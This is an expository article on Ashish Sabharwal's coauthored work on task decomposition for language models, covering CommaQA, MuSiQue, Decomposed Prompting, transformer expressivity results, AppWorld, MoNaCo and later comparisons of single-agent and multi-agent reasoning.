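# Ashish Sabharwal's research on task decomposition: CommaQA, Decomposed Prompting and ADaPT

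## Ashish Sabharwal's part in the work, and the ideas it starts from

Task decomposition means solving a hard problem by splitting it into easier sub-tasks, solving those, and combining the results. Programmers have long worked this way, and in recent years researchers have tried it with language models. These models are trained to continue text, and with the right input they can answer questions or choose actions. Ashish Sabharwal, a computer scientist at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, co-wrote three papers on the subject between 2021 and 2024. CommaQA is a set of artificial questions for testing whether a model can learn to solve a task by asking other systems questions. Decomposed Prompting is a method that gives each kind of sub-task its own prompt or tool. ADaPT splits a task only after a direct attempt has failed. All three papers concern what models can do and how efficiently.

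### The people

Tushar Khot, also of Ai2, is the most consistently prominent author in the series. *Hey AI, Can You Solve Complex Tasks by Talking to Agents?* (Khot, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) introduced CommaQA, and *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method of that name. Khot is first author of both and Sabharwal is last. Archiki Prasad led ADaPT, partly during an internship at Ai2. According to dblp's *Ashish Sabharwal*, his page in an online bibliography of computer science, Sabharwal is fifth of ADaPT's seven authors and Khot is last. In this field the last place often goes to a senior researcher, but author order cannot show who had which idea, and it would be wrong to treat the three papers as Sabharwal's own.

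Sabharwal came to task decomposition from logic and search. His Ai2 biography, *Ashish Sabharwal*, lists a doctorate from the University of Washington in 2005, five years at Cornell and more than three at IBM Watson, where he was on a team that won in competitions for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. He joined Ai2 in mid-2014 and was still there in June 2026, when *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) gave it as his affiliation. His exact title is less clear. In May 2024 the Ai2 biography called him a Senior Research Scientist. The Org's *Ashish Sabharwal*, a commercial directory entry, has "Principal Research Scientist" at the top but the older title in the text below.

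### One question, two steps

Decomposed Prompting gives the example question "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Lost Gravity is a roller coaster. To answer, one first asks which company made it and finds Mack Rides, then asks which country Mack Rides is from and finds Germany. Researchers call this a multi-hop question, because the answer requires combining several facts, each of which a simpler question can find. The second question has to wait for the first answer, because the name Mack Rides doesn't appear in the original question. Splitting the question also changes its meaning slightly, since a German company could build a ride in another country, so decomposition can introduce an error before any facts are looked up.

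When Khot and his co-authors wrote, the standard way to give such a task to a language model was a few-shot prompt, which teaches the task through a handful of worked examples, without retraining the model. In the simplest version, each example is a pair (Q, A), a question and its answer, and the prompt ends with a new question for the model to answer. The examples, the new question and any documents make up the context, which is all the text a model reads in one call. Its maximum length is the context window, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Much of Decomposed Prompting used GPT-3 models with a window of 2,049 tokens, a few pages of text, so longer documents left less room for worked examples.

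Chain of thought adds intermediate reasoning steps to the examples. Each example becomes a triple (Q, (T₁, …, Tₖ), A), where the Ts are the steps, and the model learns from these examples to write out its own steps before it answers. For the roller coaster, the chain might be "Mack Rides manufactured Lost Gravity; Mack Rides is from Germany; so the answer is Germany." The model writes all of this within one context, and a single set of examples has to teach it both how to divide the question and how to carry out each part. A system could instead put the two sub-questions to a model in separate calls, or send one of them to a different model or a search engine. That takes more engineering, and it is not obvious that the extra work is worthwhile.

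### Right answers from a single fact

To test whether decomposition helps, researchers need questions that actually require several steps, and these are hard to find. If the documents that accompany the Lost Gravity question mention only one country, for example, a model could answer "Germany" without identifying Mack Rides.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, showed how common such shortcuts are in HotpotQA, a widely used collection of two-hop questions written by crowdworkers. Their single-hop model scored 67 F1, about the same as the best multi-hop models at the time. F1 measures the word overlap between a model's answer and the correct one, here on a scale from 0 to 100, so "Barack Obama" scores 80 if the correct answer is "President Barack Obama". People who saw only some of the necessary paragraphs still answered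 over 80% of the questions.

A model can score well on a multi-hop dataset by using shortcuts, without combining any facts. Shortcuts are also a problem for work on decomposition. In the CommaQA paper, Khot and colleagues argued that training on final answers alone encourages a model to learn them. Such a model may ask one single-hop question and stop, without learning how to question other systems in sequence.

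Sabharwal and Khot had already worked on a remedy with Harsh Trivedi and Niranjan Balasubramanian of Stony Brook University. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from HotpotQA that asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. A reader should first work out that the author is Kurt Vonnegut. But the accompanying paragraphs mention only one person best known for a satirical novel, so the reader can skip that step and still find the answer.

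A calculation in the same paper shows why this is hard to remove by training. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all k steps right with probability at most pᵏ. If it can also guess the last answer without the earlier ones, it succeeds with some probability r that doesn't depend on the length of the chain. With p = 0.9 and k = 4, the full chain succeeds at most 66% of the time, so a model that can guess the final answer 70% of the time does better by skipping the first three steps. A dataset that rewards multi-step reasoning therefore has to keep r below pᵏ.

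Trivedi and colleagues built their multi-hop questions by combining single-hop questions from five existing datasets based on Wikipedia. They looked for pairs in which the answer to one question is a named entity that the other mentions. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) combine into "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

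They then tried to break each pair. They deleted the linking name from the later question, leaving something like "Who succeeded ___?", and gave it to trained question-answering models along with the right paragraph and nine distracting ones. If the models could still find the answer, the pair was no good. Opening questions had to pass a different test, in which models tried to answer them with no paragraph at all. Written out, with M a strong trained model, C the accompanying paragraphs and aᵢ the answer to sub-question qᵢ, the aim was:

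- M(qᵢ with aⱼ deleted; C) ≠ aᵢ, wherever qᵢ depends on the answer to qⱼ;
- M(qᵢ; no text) ≠ aᵢ, for every sub-question (in practice they enforced this only for opening questions).

The researchers kept only 26.5% of the later questions. They assembled the remaining pairs into chains and branching graphs of two to four hops, and crowdworkers wrote the final wording. For example, "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" takes three hops, from Belfast to Northern Ireland to the pound sterling. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs. The distractors are paragraphs that answer other questions in the pool, so that irrelevant text does not stand out by its style. The training and test sets share no sub-questions, sub-answers or supporting paragraphs. The dataset has 24,814 questions, each with its correct decomposition, and a second version adds an unanswerable counterpart to each.

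The effort partly succeeded. A model that reads only one paragraph scored 64.8 F1 on HotpotQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue. When the researchers left out the deletion test, the same model scored 59.2, and when they split the data at random it scored 85.1. A rerun of the test with models trained on the finished data would have kept 79.0% of the later questions, which leaves about a fifth that a model can answer without the earlier step. The test also relied on models from 2021. A larger model with more facts in its weights may be able to answer questions that those models could not, which would make some of the hops optional again. *ConRAG* (2026), a paper on inferring multi-hop relations, still uses the dataset.

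MuSiQue also gave early, mixed evidence on whether decomposition helps. The systems Trivedi and colleagues tested included one that picked out the relevant paragraphs and answered directly, and another that split the question first and used the same method on each part. The direct system did better on the test set (52.3 F1 against 49.0) but worse on the validation set (47.3 against 49.8). Replacing the splitting system's own decompositions with correct ones added 9.4 points but still left it far below the human score of 78.0, so poor splitting was only part of the problem.

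### What written steps make possible

Alongside this empirical work, Sabharwal has studied what transformers can compute, mostly with William Merrill. The transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which handles all positions in parallel. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that this design limits what a transformer can compute. They assumed that the network stores its internal numbers with O(log n) bits for an input of n tokens, that its feedforward parts need memory at most proportional to their input, and that it answers without reading back its own output. Such a transformer can solve only problems in uniform TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size whose gates check whether enough of their inputs are on. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class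 of problems solvable in polynomial time, then no such transformer can solve systems of linear equations in general. The limit applies to exact solutions on sufficiently long inputs, so a real model may still solve short cases easily. The result has held up. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, places essentially all known results for transformers without chain of thought inside TC⁰.

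A chain of thought removes the last of those assumptions, because the model can use the tokens it has written as memory. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much this adds for different numbers of steps. If the steps grow only with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer stays within L, the problems solvable in logarithmic memory, and gains little. If they grow in proportion to the input, it can simulate any finite-state machine, such as one that tracks the order of five cups through a long series of swaps. Without written steps it cannot do this for every such machine, unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, which is believed to be larger. With polynomially many steps, transformers solve exactly the problems in P. The positive results assume an idealised form of attention, a rule that no position attends to itself, and a slight generalisation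 of the usual normalisation between layers. In the newest extension, Li and colleagues proved that a chain of thought can run t steps of an ordinary program on an input of length n in about t·log²(n + t) tokens, if the network's width may grow slowly with the input. The older method, which simulated a Turing machine, needed on the order of t² tokens.

These theorems explain why writing out steps can matter, but they don't support splitting the steps across separate prompts. The chains in the proofs run within a single context, where polynomially many steps suffice for every problem in P, so in principle no polynomial-time problem requires a second prompt. The proofs also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them or that a handful of examples will then get the model to produce the right steps. Any advantage of separate prompts has to come from what actual models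 learn and the mistakes they make, which only experiments can establish.

The CommaQA experiments test whether a model can learn to delegate, going beyond Text Modular Networks, an earlier system of Khot's that learned to phrase sub-questions for existing models. The Decomposed Prompting experiments test whether each kind of sub-task needs its own prompt, or whether it is enough to answer sub-questions in order of difficulty, as in least-to-most prompting. The ADaPT experiments examine when a system should split a task, since a model might finish it directly with a method such as ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with actions.

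## CommaQA: learning to solve a task by questioning other systems

Many existing systems do one job well, such as answering questions about a table or doing arithmetic. CommaQA poses the problem of training a model to solve harder tasks by putting questions to them. Khot and colleagues call each such system an agent, by which they mean anything that takes text and returns text, from a commercial voice assistant to a short program. The model has three inputs to learn from:

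- question-answer pairs (x, y) for the complex task, relatively few of them;
- agents f₁, …, fₘ, which can solve the task between them;
- examples of the questions that each agent fᵢ accepts, which also show what it can do.

The model must discover which questions to ask, which agent to ask and in what order, without being given a decomposition. Its only feedback is whether the final answer is right.

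### Invented facts and exact agents

The people, films and companies in CommaQA have made-up names, so a model can't draw on facts from its earlier training. Each question also comes with a new random set of facts, which stops the model from memorising them. The agents are Python functions that match a question against fixed templates and look up the answer. Their answers are always correct, but they can't answer a question that fits none of their templates. The agent that holds a given kind of fact can also change, so the text agent may hold film awards for one question and the table agent may hold them for the next.

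CommaQA has three sets of 10,000 questions, with 8,000 of each for training. In the explicit set, which is about films, the wording of each question spells out the steps needed to answer it, while in the implicit set it doesn't. For example, answering "What objects has Calcid helped to make?" requires finding Calcid's companies, then the materials they produce, and then the objects that use those materials. The same question about Stoptite requires going through technologies and devices instead, and a system can tell which route works only from the facts. The numeric set is about sports and adds comparisons and arithmetic. Its questions take 4.7 steps on average, compared with 2.7 in the explicit set.

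One question from the explicit set is "What awards have movies written by people born in 1905 won?" The correct decomposition has three steps:

1. Ask the text agent "Who were born in the year 1905?" The answer is a list with one name, Gigafuna.
2. Ask the table agent "What movies has Gigafuna written?" The answer is Pneumodendron, Pipesia and Riften.
3. Ask the table agent which awards each of the three films received, and merge the answers into one list: Pludgel, Dessication and Pianogram.

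The table agent accepts only one film at a time, so the last step needs an operator, a small routine that turns one question into several. "Project" takes a list and a question with a blank, asks the question once for every item x, and returns the pairs (x, answer for x). Further routines then keep only the answers, flatten them into a single list and remove duplicates. "Select" asks a question once, and "filter" keeps the items for which the answer is yes. For "Who threw discuses shorter than 51.8?", the system lists the throwers, collects each one's throws, finds each one's shortest, and keeps the throwers whose shortest is below 51.8, such as Lobsteroid, who threw 65.6 and 46.0. At every step, the model must choose an operator, an agent and a wording that the agent accepts.

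### Text Modular Networks

To learn such chains, the CommaQA team reused a design of their own. Khot, Khashabi and colleagues (2020), in *Text Modular Networks*, trained a generator D that reads the original question Q and everything asked and answered so far, then writes the next sub-question qᵢ and names the system tᵢ that should answer it:

(tᵢ, qᵢ) = D(Q, q₁, a₁, …, qᵢ₋₁, aᵢ₋₁)

That system returns the answer aᵢ, and the loop continues until D generates an end marker. The first version, ModularQA, could call two systems, a question-answering model and a calculator.

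The researchers produced decompositions for it by working backwards from the answers, rather than writing them by hand. One question was about how many years the services sector took to rebound, and the answer is 1. The accompanying paragraph contains the years 2002 and 2003, which differ by 1, so these are probably the intermediate answers. A second model then generated questions that lead to each of them, such as "When did the services sector start to take a dip?" This method produced usable chains for half of the training questions, but it relied on hand-written rules for five types of question.

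When answering, ModularQA samples several possible next questions, sends each to the appropriate system, scores the partial chains and extends the best one. Without this search, F1 fell from 87.9 to 60.2 on a selected part of DROP, a dataset of numerical questions about paragraphs, and from 61.8 to 42.4 on HotpotQA. The most likely sub-question was often one that the chosen system couldn't answer as phrased but could answer when it was worded differently.

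### The results on CommaQA

CommaQA provides no hand-written rules for finding the intermediate answers. Khot and colleagues therefore tried a brute-force search that sampled questions at each step and favoured those sharing words with the original question. They treated every chain that ended in the right answer as a correct decomposition and trained the generator on those chains. For comparison, they trained ordinary T5 language models to answer directly from the agents' facts. Each system's score is the percentage of questions for which it gave exactly the right list of answers.

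| System | Explicit | Implicit | Numeric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator trained from answers alone, 10 questions sampled per step | 17.0 | 0 | 0 |
| T5-Large, given all the facts | 0.9 | 10.2 | 35.4 |
| T5-3B, given the facts and trained with the relevant ones marked | 42.3 | 49.9 | 43.4 |
| Generator trained on gold decompositions, likeliest next question only | 75.4 | 36.0 | 100 |
| Generator trained on gold decompositions, with search | 100 | 100 | 100 |

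Training from answers alone failed because the search found too few chains to learn from. It succeeded for only 421 explicit questions, 27 numeric ones and no implicit ones. With 20 samples per step, it found chains for 1,669 explicit questions, and accuracy on the development set rose to 98.9%, but this took about 700,000 calls to the agents. The researchers saw no gain on the other two sets even with 2 million calls, although the counts in their appendix stop at about 1.5 million for the implicit set and 351,000 for the numeric one. Word overlap is a much more useful guide when the question spells out its steps.

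Gold decompositions, correct lists of sub-questions supplied with the training examples, removed that difficulty. The generator still needed search on the explicit and implicit sets, where the same wording can require different chains depending on the facts. It also did worse on new combinations of familiar steps, falling to 79.4% on explicit questions and 97.6% on numeric ones, compared with 39.2% and 23.8% for T5-3B. On the explicit questions, the generator's main error was writing sensible sub-questions in a form that no agent accepted. A more flexible agent might have answered them.

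The comparison isn't a fair test of delegation against a single model, because the winning system had learned from gold decompositions, which the challenge withholds. Khot and colleagues did not train a single model to write out the same steps with the facts in its context, so their results can't separate the benefit of asking agents from the benefit of having seen the steps. Scoring by exact match also makes the gap look larger. T5-3B got 42.3% of the explicit answers exactly right, but its F1 was 75.7, so many of its wrong lists were partly correct.

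Perfect agents help too, because errors build up over a chain of calls, as in the MuSiQue calculation. The question about awards takes five calls, and agents that were right 95% of the time would answer all five correctly only 77% of the time. Real agents also receive questions in far more varied language than a few dozen templates can produce.

The researchers ran the test with gold decompositions only to show that the questions were unambiguous and that the agents could solve them. They wrote that learning without such help "still remains highly elusive". Their argument for delegation was largely practical, since a voice assistant may depend on private data that nobody else can train a model on. The Decomposed Prompting experiments, which reuse CommaQA with few-shot prompts, come closer to a fair comparison with a single model.

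### Learning from the final answer

CommaQA left open how a model could learn to delegate from answers alone. The Text Modular Networks paper had already suggested reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. By 2025 this worked for teaching models to use search engines. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) let a model reason in text and write a search query whenever it needed one. A program ran the query, inserted the top three passages from Wikipedia and let the model continue. The reward depended only on whether the final answer exactly matched the correct one. Neither *Search-R1* nor *ReSearch* (2025), which introduced a similar method, gave the model example searches or decompositions.

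Jin and his co-authors trained models on questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, which has simpler questions, and tested them on seven datasets. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, averaged 43.1% exact matches. The same family of models averaged 30.4% with a single search before answering, and 27.6% after reinforcement learning without a search engine. On MuSiQue, the dataset designed to block shortcuts, the trained model scored 19.6%, compared with 5.8% for a single search.

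Search-R1 probably succeeded where brute force had failed because it started with a model that could already write plausible queries. Its task was also easier in one respect, since a search engine accepts any text, while CommaQA's agents reject most wordings. And a model can still earn the reward by using the shortcuts in HotpotQA.

### AppWorld

AppWorld, which Sabharwal, Trivedi, Khot and others published in 2024, has longer tasks. It simulates nine everyday apps, such as Amazon, Spotify and Gmail, with 457 functions that a program can call. An agent, meaning a model that acts in an environment over many steps, writes Python code, sees the result and continues. Hidden tests check the state of the apps at the end. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how language models could keep improving, a task uses 9.5 functions on average, and some calls need the output of earlier ones, much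 as in CommaQA.

Reinforcement learning works here as well, as Pu, Li and colleagues found in *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026). They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, on only 90 AppWorld tasks and gave a reward only if every test passed. Their method makes n attempts at the same task and learns from the differences between them, so it learns nothing from a task when all n attempts fail or all succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of getting a mixture is

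1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt at a hard task has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 34% with 8 attempts and 81% with 32. CommaQA's implicit set was the extreme case because the search never reached a right answer, so there was nothing to learn from. Pu and his co-authors made 32 attempts at every task in each of 90 rounds, about 259,000 attempts in all. The model's success rate rose from 32.4% to 83.2% on the normal test tasks and from 19.7% to 66.1% on a harder set that includes unfamiliar apps. A version with 8 attempts per task scored 16.4 points lower, though it also had less training overall. Giving partial credit for passing some of the tests did not improve results.

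A single run of the trained model topped the public leaderboard in February 2026, with 86.9% on the normal tasks and 67.6% on the harder ones. Systems can also reach similar scores on the normal tasks without training on AppWorld. Pu and colleagues also list Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 83.9% on these tasks with ReAct alone and 89.3% with a collection of written skills. A system that reuses stored decompositions reached 98.2% with Sonnet 4.6, but its score isn't comparable because it handles related tasks together and debugs its solutions during the test. Progress has been fast. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld*, a page compiled from the leaderboard's records, shows an overall pass rate of 27.0% for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and 73.2% for Qwen3-14B.

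Sabharwal also co-wrote a harder version, *AppWorld-UL* (2026), in which an agent has to question its user as well as the apps. Each of its 516 tasks omits information, is impossible as stated or requires the user's approval. The best system completed 48.6% of them.

### MoNaCo

*MoNaCo* (Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark that Sabharwal co-wrote, contains 1,315 questions that people might plausibly ask, unlike CommaQA's artificial ones. One example is whether women are more likely to lead left-wing than right-wing parties in European countries. That question draws on 719 Wikipedia pages, while the average is 43. The decompositions have only about five steps, but many steps apply to every item in a list, as with CommaQA's "project" operator, so an average question expands into 66 or 67 simpler ones. The researchers also used decomposition to make the dataset. Skilled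 workers wrote the steps, other workers answered the simple questions, and a program combined the results.

OpenAI's o3 did best in the original tests, with an F1 of 61.2 without search, but it answered only 38.7% of the questions perfectly. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B scored no more than about 59 even with all the relevant pages in the context, so finding the evidence was only part of the difficulty. Adding the top 20 results of a simple keyword search made both models worse. Worked examples with complete chains of sub-questions raised GPT-4o's score from 49.0 to 55.1 without separate calls, while examples with short explanations didn't help.

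More elaborate systems have not clearly beaten o3's score. In *PANINI-DR* (2026), Turali, Rajesh and colleagues ran eight research systems on the open model gpt-oss-120b and got F1 scores from 35.9 to 61.2. Their own system, which plans sub-questions and checks each answer before using it, came fifth with 54.9, although it was the best of the eight on two other benchmarks. In *Pix2Evidence* (2026), GPT-5 with a search tool scored between 46.7 and 48.2, below the 60.1 that Wolfson and his co-authors measured for GPT-5 without search. The search budgets and grading methods differ, so this comparison doesn't establish that searching hurts. The models tested are also well behind the best of late 2026, which may do considerably better.

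None of these reinforcement-learning studies used CommaQA, so none has solved its implicit and numeric sets by learning from answers alone. They do show that a capable pretrained model can learn to use tools without gold decompositions, as long as some of its early attempts succeed.

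## Decomposed Prompting: a separate prompt for each kind of sub-task

CommaQA's generator had to send its questions to existing agents, and it worked well only after training on thousands of gold decompositions. Khot and colleagues dropped this training in Decomposed Prompting. A few worked examples show a large language model how to split a task, and a few more show it how to do each kind of sub-task. The researchers could therefore design these sub-task helpers to suit the decomposition.

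### How a program runs

The decomposer is a prompted model that chooses each sub-task and where to send it. For a question Q, it produces a "prompting program" of the form

P = ((f₁, Q₁, A₁), …, (fₖ, Qₖ, Aₖ)),

where Qᵢ is a sub-question, fᵢ is the sub-task handler that receives it and Aᵢ is that handler's answer. The last answer, Aₖ, is the answer to Q. The decomposer writes the program one step at a time. It names a handler and writes a sub-question, and then the controller, a fixed ordinary program, sends the sub-question to the handler and adds the answer to the decomposer's context. This continues until the decomposer writes an end marker.

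One of the paper's examples is to join the first letters of the words in "Jack Ryan" with a space:

1. The "split" handler lists the words: Jack, Ryan.
2. The letter-position handler finds the first letter of each word. The controller asks it once per word and gets J and R.
3. The "merge" handler joins them: "J R".

The decomposer then writes the end marker, and the controller returns "J R". The loop over words in step 2 is the "project" operator from CommaQA. The merge prompt contains only examples of joining strings, so a researcher can test it alone, improve it or replace it with a line of code.

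A chain of thought would do all of this in a single context. Least-to-most prompting is closer to Khot's method. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had a model list simpler sub-problems and then solve them in order, ending with the original question. The earlier questions and answers stayed in the prompt. To join the last letters of "think, machine, learning", the model first solves "think, machine" (ke) and then adds the g. On lists of 12 words, a GPT-3 model scored 74.0% this way and 31.8% with a chain of thought. Increasing the number of examples in the chain-of-thought prompt from two to eight raised that score only to 38.4%.

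Decomposed Prompting has a looser structure. The decomposer can write a sub-question after seeing the earlier answers, the sub-questions don't have to go from easiest to hardest, and no handler has to answer the original question.

### Handlers that split, repeat or search

A handler can itself be a program. Khot and his co-authors found that GPT-3 struggled to pick out a particular letter of a word, such as the third, no matter how many examples they gave it. They split that sub-task again, so that one prompt lists the letters with their positions and another selects the right entry.

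A prompt can also call itself. To reverse a list, the decomposer cuts it in half, sends each half back to the same prompt and joins the results in the opposite order. Lists of three items or fewer go to an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt.

Khot and colleagues wrote that reversing n items by halves takes O(log n) model calls, compared with O(n) for a version that removes one item at a time. This is a mistake, because both halves need reversing. The number of reversal calls is

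T(n) = 1 + T(⌊n/2⌋) + T(⌈n/2⌉), with T(n) = 1 for n ≤ 3.

Repeatedly halving a list of 12 takes 7 calls: one for the whole list, two for the halves of six and four for the groups of three. A list of 24 takes 15, so the number of calls grows linearly with the list's length. The depth grows logarithmically, from three levels for 12 items to four for 24, so running the halves in parallel would save time. Removing one item at a time takes more calls, 10 for 12 items and 22 for 24, though the growth is still linear. This version was more accurate on the longer lists.

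A handler can also be a search engine. For the Lost Gravity question, one handler searches for the roller coaster's maker, and a model reads the name from the retrieved paragraphs. The decomposer puts that name into the next search. A final handler uses the paragraphs from both searches to answer the original question.

### The experiments with GPT-3

The experiments date from 2022 and used models far weaker than today's. Khot and colleagues published most of the scores only as graphs, so the direction of a result is often clearer than its size.

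In the letter-joining test, the examples in every prompt used three-word names and asked for the first, fourth or last letter of each word. The test questions asked for the third letter of each word in names of three to five words. Decomposed Prompting stayed close to 100% as the names grew longer, while chain of thought and least-to-most prompting did worse. Its remaining errors came from the handlers, such as choosing "c" as the third letter of "Nancy".

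For list reversal, the researchers used an older model, text-davinci-001, because text-davinci-002 already solved the task. The examples in the prompts had three to five items, and the test lists had up to ten. Chain-of-thought prompting didn't generalize to the longer lists, while recursive decomposition did much better. The newer model's success suggests that some gains from decomposition disappear once models overcome a particular weakness.

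In the CommaQA test, the single model was also given worked examples of the steps, which it had not been given in the original experiments. The team shrank the explicit set so that four examples would fit in GPT-3's context window. Decomposed Prompting was more accurate than chain-of-thought prompting, and using separate handlers for different types of question improved its accuracy slightly. On new combinations of steps, chain-of-thought accuracy fell while the accuracy of the decomposed versions rose a little, though the researchers noted that these questions used relations that were easier for their handlers.

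The team also tested 300 questions from each of three multi-hop datasets in an open-domain setting, where the system has to find its own evidence. Searching separately for each sub-question beat a single search with the whole question, except when Codex, a GPT-3 model trained on code, answered questions from HotpotQA. In that case the two methods scored about the same, perhaps because many HotpotQA questions don't require both hops. This experiment compares several searches with one, so it can't show that the separate prompts were responsible for the gain.

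The largest reported gains are on arithmetic word problems, where accuracy rose from 78% to 95% on MultiArith and from 36% to 50.6% on GSM8K. The gains came from extracting answers more reliably, not from better reasoning. The usual program looked for a number after the words "answer is", so it missed the answer in a chain of thought that ended "So he will need 4 * 30 / 15 = 8 packs of gum". Khot and his co-authors instead used a second GPT-3 prompt to extract the number from the finished chain.

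### Why the separate prompts did better

The argument for separate prompts is that errors build up over a chain of steps. If each of ten independent steps works 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time. Raising each step to 99% raises that to about 90%. Small improvements to each handler can therefore make the whole task much more reliable, and separate prompts make it easier to find and fix the weak step.

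The most informative control used a single chain of thought that spelled out the entire procedure: list the words, number the letters of each, select the right letter from each, and join them. This "rolled-out" chain did worse than the separate prompts on both letter joining and list reversal, so spelling out the right steps was not enough to match the separate prompts.

The two conditions also differed in their worked examples. In the published letter-joining prompts, the decomposed system has 21 examples across five prompts, while the rolled-out chain has three. The difference is smaller than these counts suggest, because the three chains contain nine demonstrations of selecting a letter and the dedicated handler has only six. The rolled-out prompt therefore includes plenty of examples of the step that failed in both of the chain's published errors. The handlers' examples are more varied,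 though, and include joining with commas or with nothing in between.

The number of calls is a bigger difference. A three-word name takes 21 model calls, counting every step and end marker that a decomposer writes, while the chain takes one. Khot and his co-authors did not give the chain a similar amount of computation, for example by sampling several chains and taking a majority vote. Such a control can change the result. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies of multi-agent systems, in which several model calls exchange text. The multi-agent system had beaten a single attempt by one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared when the single model's answer was chosen by a vote over several attempts.

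Length is a more plausible explanation for the decomposed system's higher scores than the controller's loop over the words. A five-word name requires a longer chain than any in the examples, while each call to the letter handler looks the same however many words there are. The loop is ordinary code and can't skip a word, which might have given the system an unfair advantage, but the scores were exactly the same when the decomposer wrote the question for each word itself.

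### The case for one context

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argued that splitting a task usually hurts more than it helps. They use "single agent" to mean a model that reasons in one context, and "multi-agent system" to mean several model calls that pass messages to each other.

Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context and M the messages that a multi-agent system produces from C. Since M depends on Y only through C, the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, gives

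I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. The lowest achievable error rate is therefore at least as good with C as with M, because a system that has C can always write the messages itself and then proceed as the multi-agent system would.

To test this, Tran and Kiela gave both designs the same budget of thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. The single agent could use the whole budget in one call. In the sequential system, the closest to Khot's method, a planner split the question into steps, each step got an equal share of the budget, and another call combined the results. Other versions solved sub-tasks in parallel or had two models answer and criticise each other. The questions came from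 FRAMES, a multi-hop dataset, and the four-hop part of MuSiQue. The table gives the average accuracy in percent over both datasets and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel sub-tasks | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 38.0 |
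| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.0 |

At budgets of 500 tokens or more, the single agent has the best average. At 100 tokens it trails most of the alternatives, but Tran and Kiela discount that budget as too small for useful reasoning. The advantage over the sequential system is clear for some models. With 5,000 tokens on MuSiQue, the DeepSeek model scored 41.9% as a single agent and 32.3% in the sequential system. Debate comes much closer at high budgets, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue it beat the single agent by 47.0% to 41.9%. Models often used fewer tokens than the budget allowed, and the control over Gemini's thinking was only approximate.

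Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed 96 of these comparisons and found that the multi-agent systems trailed by an average of only 0.7 percentage points and were ahead in 32. "Usually as good, for less effort" is therefore a safer reading of the results than the paper's title.

Splitting also changes which questions a model gets right. With 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 questions correctly only as a single agent and 72 only as a sequential system. Tran and Kiela found that the sequential system considered about twice as many people, places and things in its reasoning. This sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had missed, but more often it drifted away from the question.

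### When one context falls short

The proof assumes that C contains everything the other system uses and that the single agent uses C perfectly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi makes the related point that the inequality applies to an ideal reader, so it doesn't establish which of two real systems will do better with equal tokens.

The first assumption fails when a handler searches Wikipedia, because the search results were not in C. Tran and Kiela excluded tools from their study. But a single agent can also search, and Search-R1 puts the results into one context. The need for new information therefore justifies tools, but it justifies separate prompts only when the material won't fit in one context window. A handler that only prompts the same model again adds no facts. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) makes this point, and its main experiments used decompositions that people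 had checked, so the failure was not due to poor decomposition.

Dividing the evidence when it does fit in one prompt can greatly reduce accuracy. In a test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B each saw part of the evidence and debated the answer. They were right 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, while one copy with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time.

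Khot's own experiments violated the first assumption in a different way. The handlers had worked examples that the single chain lacked, because GPT-3's small context window left little room to add them. Window size is now much less of a constraint, since even gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, has a window of 131,072 tokens.

The second assumption is weaker, since models often use long or messy contexts badly. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the context they gave to Qwen3-30B. When they masked 30% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, the single agent was still ahead. At 70%, the sequential system did better. When they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences, the single agent stayed ahead even at the highest level of damage.

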